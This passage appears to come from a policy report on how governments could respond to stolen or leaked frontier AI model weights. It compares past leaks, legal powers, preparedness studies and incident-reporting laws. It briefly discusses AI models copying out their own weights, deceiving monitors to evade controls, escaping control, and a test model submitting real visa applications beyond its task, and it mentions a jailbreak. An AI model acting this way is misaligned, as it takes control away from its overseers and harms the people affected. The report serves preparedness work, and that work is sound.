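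DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found. It missed the one for Google, and it told neither the Dutch government nor the browser makers. The warning came at the end of August from an Iranian user whose Chrome browser had rejected the certificate. Chrome rejected it because Google had built the correct keys for its own sites into the browser. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 IP addresses that had received the false certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran.

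The response was then quick. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft announced on 29 August that they were withdrawing trust from DigiNotar. On 3 September the Dutch interior minister said the government no longer trusted the company's certificates, and the government took over the company's operations. DigiNotar went bankrupt later that month.

The intruder had tampered with the records, so nobody could list every false certificate. The browser makers therefore rejected everything DigiNotar had signed, including the genuine certificates used by Dutch public services. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week while agencies found replacements. Revocation worked, but it needed a list of the services that depended on the old certificates and someone with the authority to ask for a delay. It also couldn't undo weeks of eavesdropping.

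DigiNotar delayed the response to its breach by about six weeks by not reporting it. A European Union regulation adopted in 2014 required companies like it to report a significant breach within 24 hours.

### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered files from the "Equation Group", security researchers' name for hackers linked to the NSA. The free samples contained working attacks on firewalls, and Cisco quickly confirmed that one exploited a flaw it hadn't known about. The Shadow Brokers' later releases included EternalBlue, which let an attacker take over a Windows computer through its file-sharing service.

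| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers post samples and invite bids for the rest |
| January 2017 | They advertise a set of Windows tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a repair for the flaw behind EternalBlue |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue for anyone to use |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry worm spreads around the world |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya starts in Ukraine and spreads to multinational companies |

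The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. If so, the agency could tell Microsoft exactly which flaw to fix.

The repair had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The worm encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and displayed a ransom demand. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. One widely quoted estimate put global losses at $4 billion. Losses would probably have been larger if a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, hadn't registered a web address that turned out to switch the worm off.

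NotPetya struck 46 days after WannaCry and did more damage. A White House estimate put the total at about $10 billion. Merck reported losses of about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines, so it could spread from a single unpatched computer to others that had the update. Western governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russian military intelligence, neither of which had needed to break into the NSA to get its tools.

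The NSA has never publicly explained how it lost the tools. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files, but prosecutors never charged him with supplying the Shadow Brokers. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some of the tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers' first post. The group may have reconstructed them after seeing the NSA use them.

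### The CIA's hacking tools

Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole the agency's hacking tools. According to prosecutors, he copied a backup from the hacking unit's development network in April 2016. WikiLeaks began publishing the material as "Vault 7" on 7 March 2017, almost 11 months later.

The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force examined the failure in an October 2017 report, which Senator Ron Wyden released in redacted form in 2020. A year and a half after the theft, the task force could estimate only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Users had shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. It also hadn't monitored network activity or kept adequate server logs.

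The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks. Its task force wrote that if a hostile state had taken the data and kept it secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

FBI agents searched Schulte's flat within about ten days of the first publication. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for the leak and other crimes. The search and prosecution did not get the files back. WikiLeaks limited the damage somewhat by publishing mostly documents and withholding most of the working code. The documents also helped defenders such as Cisco, which studied them and found a flaw in 318 models of its network switches. Cisco told customers within ten days how to disable the vulnerable feature, and released a fix in May.

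If the CIA had noticed the copying in April 2016, it would have had months to find the thief and warn the makers of the vulnerable products before anyone published the stolen material.

### TSMC's process secrets

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and its 2-nanometre process was its newest when the theft came to light in 2025. The company said routine monitoring had revealed unauthorised activity, which it reported to the authorities. Prosecutors searched homes and workplaces in late July and detained three people.

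The alleged organiser, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies machines to chipmakers. According to the prosecutors, he asked two engineers still at TSMC for confidential documents, which he photographed to help his new employer win orders for etching machines. The alleged copying lasted from 2023 to 2025. Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee of its Taiwanese subsidiary and said it had found no evidence that the information had reached third parties.

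Taiwan already had a law for such a case. In 2022 it amended its National Security Act to make stealing "national core key technologies" a separate crime, and a later list of those technologies included techniques for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. A specialised intellectual property branch of the High Prosecutors Office investigated and, in August 2025, charged the three men in the first case of its kind. It sought sentences of 14, nine and seven years. In December prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary.

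TSMC can't make anyone forget what they have read, and investigators can't prove that nobody kept a photograph. The loss is still limited, because to make the chips a rival would also need a factory costing billions of dollars, the right machines, and engineers who can solve the problems the documents leave out. TSMC can also move on to its next process before a rival catches up.

### Which features carry over to weights

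Nuclear recovery is possible because theft removes the material, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place. An inventory of the developer's weight files would then show nothing missing. A short reporting deadline for weights therefore has to start from signs of copying, because waiting until something was found missing would start it too late. Organizations may miss these signs. The CIA had neither good logs nor monitoring, and TSMC, which did have monitoring, allegedly still missed about two years of copying.

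Stolen weights also can't be disabled the way DigiNotar's certificates were. A false certificate works only if the victim's browser accepts it, so a few browser makers could disable all of DigiNotar's certificates at once. The holder of stolen weights can run them on a server that doesn't check whether they are still valid.

A developer could make some thefts harmless by encrypting stored weights and keeping the key in separate hardware. Someone who stole only a backup could not read it. But chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so encryption gives less protection against an intruder who reaches the machines where the model is running.

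A leaked model is harder to contain than a leaked hacking tool because no single repair addresses everything the model can be used for. Suppose 100,000 computers share a flaw and their owners repair 98% of them. An exploit for that flaw can now reach only 2,000, and it stops working when the last owner installs the update. Someone with a leaked model that is good at hacking can attack the same 2,000 computers, then use the model to look for a different flaw in the 98,000 that were repaired. They can also use it to write fraudulent emails or plan a laboratory experiment.

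TSMC's case is the least alarming of the permanent losses because its secrets were instructions for a long and difficult process. That reason doesn't apply to weights, which are the finished product and need only a suitable server and software to run.

All the permanent losses, including stolen weights, become less valuable with time. Owners repair flaws, chipmakers develop new processes, and newer models overtake a stolen one. The organisation of the nuclear response also applies to weights, because it doesn't depend on the physics of uranium. AI developers could make a brief first report that they are free to retract, and officials could treat a transfer of weights as hostile until someone explains it. A trained team could practise every year with the people who would respond to a real leak.

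The DigiNotar case also suggests that if a developer's records are too incomplete to show which systems an intruder reached, it should replace every password and key, not only those it knows the intruder used.

### What the cases do to the two views

These cases weaken the containment view's claim that stolen weights can be recovered. Nuclear weapons were recovered because their owners could count them. The NSA and the CIA couldn't count the copies of their stolen files, and arrests came too late to matter. The TSMC case is more encouraging, since the secrets apparently went to one supplier and not to a rival chipmaker. But the prosecutors were dealing with named people inside Taiwan who had no interest in publishing what they took. Prosecutors wouldn't have those advantages against a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous leaker.

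The cases support a more modest form of containment, which is delaying publication. The Shadow Brokers announced their theft eight months before they published EternalBlue, and Microsoft released a patch in the last of those months. If the group had published EternalBlue in its first post, attackers could have built a worm before any patch existed. A delay of months can therefore be valuable even when nobody recovers the files. But the thieves chose this delay, so it doesn't show that a government could have caused one.

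The evidence strongly supports the permanence view's claim that stolen files cannot be recovered once they have spread, but it is mixed on how much speeding up defences helps. In 2017, defenders had a tested patch for a known flaw, free to most users, about two months before the first attack. By the estimates above, WannaCry and NotPetya still cost about $14 billion together. After a leak of weights, defenders would not initially know which flaws to patch first. Supporters of adaptation therefore need a plan for getting patches installed as well as written.

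The permanent cases are also a biased sample, because they became public only when someone published the files or got caught. The comparison would leave out thefts of similar secrets where neither happened, so the true detection record may be worse than it looks here.

| What was lost | How the owner finds out | Reporting deadline | Who leads | Recovered or made useless? | Standing teams | Exercised or used |
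|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material or a weapon | Guards, alarms and stock counts | 15 minutes to 1 hour | The department with custody, for weapons; the FBI, for theft of civilian material | Recoverable; staff can disable some weapons | Military task forces and Energy Department search teams | Yearly weapons exercise; used after accidents |
| Dangerous pathogens | Stock checks, which miss small samples | Immediately; written form in 7 days | The FBI, for theft, with the CDC or APHIS | Recoverable until someone grows more | FBI and public health specialists | Yearly laboratory drills; large search in 2003 |
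| Cryptographic keys (DigiNotar) | A user's browser raised the alarm | None clear in 2011; 24 hours under the later EU rule | Dutch interior ministry, with browser makers | Revocable within days | Government cyber team and browser security staff | Used in 2011 |
| NSA tools | The thieves announced it | None public | The NSA and the FBI | Permanent; each exploit fades as owners install repairs | Software makers' security teams | Used in 2017; installation too slow |
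| CIA tools | WikiLeaks published them | None public | The CIA and the FBI | Permanent; repairs blunt some tools | Task force formed after the leak | Used in 2017 |
| TSMC process secrets | Company monitoring | No fixed deadline in the National Security Act | Taiwan's High Prosecutors Office | Permanent, but hard to use without a factory | Specialist prosecutors | First used in 2025 |
| Model weights | Logs, decoys, offers of sale or intelligence reports | Varies between AI laws | The FBI and CISA share the work under PPD-41 | Permanent once copies spread; no revocation list and no single repair | General cyber teams; none publicly dedicated to weights | CISA's 2024 AI exercises centred on other attacks; no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model |

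## Who should decide, and with what legal powers

The American plan for a lost nuclear weapon specifies in advance which department is in charge. No public plan does the same for model weights. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government can work out now who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, whom that agency would have to consult and what law would let it stop the model, even without knowing how likely the event is.

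### Decisions a developer can't take alone

A developer whose weights have leaked can close accounts on its own service, change its passwords and send takedown notices. In extraordinary cases, it can also ask a federal judge to order officers to seize stolen trade secrets without warning the holder. The decisions below require government authority.

| Decision | Who could take it in the United States | Existing power | Main limit |
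|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency | The president, or the Secretary of Homeland Security for a cyber incident | Emergency economic powers; a 2021 law on cyber incidents | The first needs a largely foreign threat; the second mainly releases money |
| Make a developer restrict access | The Commerce Department | Export licences | Courts haven't settled how far the power reaches |
| Cut off a cloud customer | The FBI, through a judge, or the Treasury | Warrants; sanctions | Officials must first identify the account or its owner |
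| Act against a foreign holder | The president | Covert or military action | Retaliation; hidden copies |
| Warn the public | The White House, CISA or the FBI | No special power needed | A warning may expose an intelligence source |
| Judge what the model can do | NIST's AI centre, with the developer | Voluntary agreements | The centre can't demand a copy |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and forbid transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A theft by a foreign state fits this description, but a public posting by an American employee fits it badly, at least until someone abroad has the file. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and the operator of a website hosting leaked weights could argue that the exemption covers them. A simpler option is for the Secretary of Homeland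 Security to declare a significant cyber incident under a 2021 law. This lets CISA draw on a special fund to help victims but doesn't let anyone give orders to a company.

The FBI is the natural choice for cutting off a cloud customer, because it can get a warrant quickly. In 2021 agents used one to delete intruders' hidden access programs from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software, without first telling the owners. The same approach might let them delete a stolen model from servers in the United States, if they could find it. But agents also need evidence for a trial, so they may prefer to leave the account open for a while. The Treasury can bar all American providers from serving the customer at once by imposing sanctions, if it knows who the customer is.

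The president should decide whether to act against a foreign holder of the weights. The law requires a written presidential finding for a covert action, and the armed forces need orders from the president or someone to whom the president has delegated that authority. Intelligence agencies would supply most of the evidence and probably carry out some of the operation. If they also made the decision, nobody outside them would check whether the evidence justified the risk.

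CISA knows the hospitals and power companies that most need a warning, and it has long experience writing technical warnings. But its staff may not know what a warning would reveal about a spy. Intelligence officials know this, but they don't suffer the consequences if an unwarned hospital is attacked. Someone senior to both has to choose, which in practice means the White House. But a president might delay a warning for political reasons, such as an approaching election or summit. One safeguard would be to let CISA publish by a set hour unless a named White House official objected in writing.

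All of these officials would depend on the developer to tell them what the stolen model can do, unless they had a second opinion. NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), could provide one, but it is poorly placed to do so in an emergency. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people hope this will bring the centre more attention and money, but critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry.

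### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department has already used existing law to act quickly on frontier models. On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without a licence, even inside the United States. It couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

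The letter followed a warning about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. An Amazon researcher had found one in Fable 5 that might help attackers, and Amazon's chief executive told officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the government's response disproportionate. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the restrictions on both models after a review.

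Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

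The lawyers doubted that these provisions supported everything in the letter. The letter seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology, when earlier controls had covered only weights or source code. It also treated answering a foreign user's request as an export, although Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

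Some of these doubts would matter less after a leak. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that export rules already cover releasing a file but are an awkward fit for a service that answers requests. Sending weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export. A website's operator might still argue that a file anyone can download counts as published, which would normally exempt it from the rules, and it isn't clear how a court would treat a stolen file.

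Commerce also gave up the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had extended export controls to model weights. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it, and National Law Review reports that Commerce's new chip rule rescinded it in November 2026. Officials could replace it before a leak happens. Mondaq suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items missing from Commerce's control list. If officials drafted a description of the weights of concern in advance, hosting companies would have one published rule to follow, and lawyers would not have to write separate letters in the first hours after a leak.

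The June directive worked because Anthropic ran the models and chose to comply. A thief would ignore such a directive, and ordering the developer to switch off its own service could do harm by depriving defenders of a model the thief can still use. In June, American organisations that defend critical infrastructure had to wait two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5. An emergency order should therefore exempt defenders from the start.

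### Executive Order 14409 and the Super Intelligence Force

Ten days before the directive, on 2 June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary way for AI companies and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. Mondaq gives the example of another developer, which on 26 June showed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. The company described this as a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. Such cooperation might help officials learn about a model before anyone steals it. But the framework is about releasing models, and a company can refuse a voluntary request.

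On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as other members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and lists former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks as outside participants.

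The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started the 120 days the force has to advise the president, so its report is due on 12 February 2027. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) says the force will also review the existing reporting channels and how agencies could respond better using their existing powers. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require developers to report such incidents, and MeriTalk (2026) reported that Clayton said the force was considering this. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

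So far the force has relied on pressure. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Clayton said officials had also told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. Anthropic had reported the episode itself and had good reason to cooperate. A company facing ruin after losing its most valuable model might first ask its lawyers whether the force had any legal power to compel it.

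The force met six companies again on 3 December about the voluntary accord they had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The controls are meant to keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways, which could make self-exfiltration less likely. But an auditor who watches how models behave may never check how well the company protects its weights from thieves.

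The force may be unable to run the response to a leak, because its public tasks are advice and coordination, and nothing published gives it command over the agencies. Its members do have direct access to the president and oversee intelligence, defence and sanctions, but its leaders also have other full-time jobs. Clayton's position is particularly awkward because he heads the intelligence agencies and would also have to settle their disputes with CISA. The next president could abolish the force by signing an order, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

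The Justice Department's own AI task force, announced on 5 November, includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main contact with Clayton's force. It also keeps prosecutors from working against each other, which would help if a leak led to several investigations. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI case. Urgent leak investigations should be exempt from any delay this causes.

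A developer that discovered a theft in December 2026 could reasonably call the FBI, CISA, NIST's AI centre, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center or, once it exists, Michael's new reporting system. All of them might be useful, but unless one is responsible for alerting the others, the developer could spend the first hours giving each of them the same information.

### Britain, the European Union and China

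The British government usually names a lead department for each kind of emergency, and ministers settle disputes in a crisis committee called COBR. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations with the force of law when an event threatens serious harm and existing law isn't enough. They could probably use it to make a British data centre shut down a leaked model. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers didn't use these powers even during the Covid pandemic, so officials could have trouble drafting AI regulations quickly.

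Planning is the weaker part of the British system. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. It also treats AI as something that gradually worsens other risks, not as a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues compare this with Britain's preparations for an influenza pandemic, which did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid. As a second check, in 2026 the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and had a team challenge the results for the first time. Officials could use a model leak as one of the test scenarios.

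The European Union has stronger powers over developers than over thieves. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which include a duty to protect the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers or order them to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. An American company that wants to keep selling in Europe has a strong incentive to comply, but neither a fine nor a withdrawal would affect a stolen copy. National security is the responsibility of each member state, so national police would have to pursue whoever holds the stolen copy. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments, which makes them too slow for the first days.

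China's national emergency plan has named AI security incidents since 2025, so officials don't first have to argue about whether the plan covers them. The plan is general, however, and leaves the details of each response to more specialised plans. China's central government also has more direct control over companies and networks than the US government does. For example, China's Cybersecurity Law lets the government temporarily restrict communications in a particular area during a serious security incident.

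Such powers would help Chinese authorities stop a public leak at home, but they depend on someone reporting the leak honestly. Local officials played down the Covid outbreak in Wuhan in its first weeks, when action would have done the most good. A Chinese company that had lost a valuable model might have similar reasons to delay reporting a leak. China's controls would also do little about copies already abroad.

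### Three studies of preparedness

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US federal government could handle three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. In the second, a model escapes human control, and in the third, people bypass a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. For each case, the paper examines how officials would detect the threat, what they could do and where the gaps are.

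The study recommended a dedicated AI emergency unit, formal plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a clearer division of work between agencies. It also recommended placing inspectors inside AI companies and setting up a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. The inspectors and hotline would help a developer or worried employee who doesn't know whom to call. The study identifies the gaps carefully, but it relies on scenarios its researchers wrote themselves and didn't test how officials would respond. It also predates the Super Intelligence Force, which does some of the coordination the study proposed but has a much broader political task.

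RAND's 2025 study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* considers how governments and developers would detect a loss-of-control emergency, escalate it and contain the system. Its central recommendation is to agree, before a crisis, on the warning signs and on who contacts whom. This also applies when a model copies its own weights, because the developer may see strange behaviour long before it can prove a leak. The recommendation is less useful for theft by a person, which doesn't change how the model behaves.

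To avoid planning for one threat at a time, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot in August 2026 that covered four classes of danger: loss of control, AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological attacks and the concentration of power. They defined three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the event, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight possible combinations in each class. This gives planners a wider range of scenarios than the ones that already worry them. By comparison, 12 of the 15 scenarios on an American planning list were about terrorism.

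They described each government capability as an action on a target, such as containing computing power, and listed 65 of them. For each scenario, a rater decided whether the capability applied, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scored its effectiveness, *E*, and its harmful side effects, *X*, from 1 to 3. The authors could then apply different decision rules to the same scores. A cautious "no-regret" rule counts a capability in a scenario if it applies and

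*E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2

while a "decisive-only" rule requires *E* = 3 and *X* ≤ 2.

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules, so a government could start organising its response before agreeing how much risk to accept. The results were very different under the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in only 4% of scenarios. Containing the deployment of a model met it in 32%, the highest share. Coordination helped a little in almost every scenario but rarely stopped a crisis by itself.

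The pilot also suggested that existing agencies could handle parts of a cyber or biological emergency without special preparation, but would struggle more with loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated were indispensable. Existing agencies might therefore partly know how to respond to the theft of a model, but be less prepared for a model that copied itself out.

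These results rest on very little evidence. The authors rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They call the ratings "arguably underpowered" and say they consider the ranking tentative. If several of the 52 unrated capabilities worked better than coordination, the order could change completely. The pilot is more useful as a method that a government could repeat with independent experts than as a guide to which capabilities to buy.

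### One lead agency or several

PPD-41 divides a cyber response between several lead agencies, and supporters of a single lead think a leak would move too fast for this. Suppose three agencies must all approve an action, and each has an 80% chance of doing so within an hour. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three approve in time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Suppose one agency acting alone would have an 80% chance of seizing a rented server before a thief collects the stolen weights. That figure is invented, but the chance would fall if several agencies had to agree first. A single lead also gives the developer one person to call and Congress one person to hold accountable.

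Supporters of shared leadership answer that catching mistakes matters as well as speed. An FBI official in charge might hold back a warning to protect an arrest, while CISA might warn so early that the thief escapes. If several agencies share the decision, it is more likely that someone will notice such a mistake. Leading the response also doesn't give an agency the others' legal powers. CISA couldn't arrest anyone even if it were in charge, and the CIA has no police powers inside the United States.

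The agency with the legal power to act may not want to use it. When Commerce published its November chip rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. The White House could settle the matter over weeks or months, but after a leak it might have to settle a similar dispute within hours.

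One compromise is to choose the lead based on who has the weights. The FBI would lead if the holder were a criminal or an insider, the White House if it were a foreign state, and CISA once the weights were public. This would put the body with the most useful powers in charge. But nobody may know who the holder is for days, and changing the lead in the middle of the response could lose time and information.

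A better compromise would separate running the response from settling disputes. The FBI could lead by default, since it would already be collecting evidence, while every agency kept its own powers. A named White House official, with a deputy on call at night, would decide any dispute the agencies hadn't resolved within an hour. The present system also sends disputes to more senior officials, but this arrangement would add a deadline and specify who decides. It would still fail if the official was afraid to decide or knew nothing about AI.

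None of the three studies compared one lead agency with shared leadership, but an exercise could. Organisers would give several teams of real officials the same leak scenario, with some teams under a single lead and others under shared leadership. An hour in, intelligence officials would ask for two more days to watch the thief, while CISA would ask to warn hospitals at once. Observers would record how long each team took to decide, whether its orders had a legal basis and whom it failed to contact.

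A few runs would be enough to show a large difference. With four teams under each arrangement, the chance that all four single-lead teams would finish ahead of the other four by luck alone is 1 in 70. But speed would matter little if those teams made worse decisions, so experts who don't know which arrangement each team used should judge the decisions. An exercise can't show whether a real thief would react as the organisers expect, and officials who know that no hospital is in danger may decide more calmly than they would in a crisis.

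NIST may be a place to start. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the agency's plans for an expert community that could hold tabletop exercises. The plans follow a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST can bring together the companies and technical staff, but it can't order cabinet officials to attend. The White House would have to do that, and it would have to send the people who would make the decisions in a real leak, because an exercise with their deputies would test the wrong people.

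## How soon to tell governments, software makers and the public

The developer is often the first to know about a leak, and officials can't respond until they know too. The developer may want to wait because investors may panic, customers may leave, and the first evidence may be a false alarm. Several governments have therefore set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but most of the new AI laws don't require developers to report stolen weights until the theft has hurt someone.

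### State laws

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists among these incidents "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". SB 53 therefore doesn't cover a theft that hasn't yet killed or injured anyone.

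The same condition weakens SB 53's faster deadline. A developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under a literal reading of the law, a weight theft becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has died or been injured, so a developer that knew a terrorist group had its model could argue that the law didn't require it to tell anyone.

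If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the incident is reportable even if it causes no injury, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A leak in which the model tricked its monitors and copied out its own weights might therefore be reportable at once, while a spy's theft of the same weights would not be.

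As Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, the developer who first notices the theft of model weights is also unlikely to see the harm that follows. Suppose a thief takes a model in March and uses it in October to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The hospital's investigators may never find out which model the attacker used, in which case the developer wouldn't know there was any harm to report.

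New York's legislature first passed a much broader definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights whenever the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators got the deadline cut to 72 hours and the duty extended to incidents that a developer reasonably believes have happened. But the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also adopted California's condition of death or bodily injury,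 in place of a definition that would have applied the deadline to most thefts.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same condition and a 72-hour deadline. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI (New York) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (Illinois).

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's legislature explained that publishing them could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". State officials may pass a report to federal agencies but don't have to, so if a developer told only California officials, the FBI might learn of the leak a day late.

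A developer could close part of the gap itself by promising, in its published safety framework, to report any confirmed weight theft within 24 hours. California and New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its framework. That amount is small compared with the value of a frontier model, but a public promise would also make it harder for the developer to defend staying silent.

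### European and federal rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this definition mostly requires harm to have happened already.

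The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, is stricter. It names the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers both theft and a model copying itself, as a kind of serious cybersecurity breach, and gives signatories five days to report one after becoming aware of it. A developer's lawyers could still argue that a theft without further harm isn't a serious incident under the Act, and companies that haven't signed aren't bound by the five-day deadline.

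American cyber rules fit a theft that hasn't hurt anyone better than the state AI laws do, because they protect information as well as people. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives covered companies 72 hours to tell CISA about a substantial incident, once CISA's final rule is in force. Under the 2024 draft rule, a substantial loss of confidentiality would count as such an incident. The draft covered larger companies in the critical infrastructure sectors, and a big AI developer would probably be covered as part of the information technology sector.

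A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule also requires listed companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The Attorney General can delay the filing for up to 30 days, and then extend the delay, if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. After a theft from a listed developer, officials might therefore have less than a week to decide whether they want the public to know.

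| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Covers a theft that has hurt nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Weight theft that "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority for the 24-hour report | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule | An office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another authority for the 24-hour report | No |
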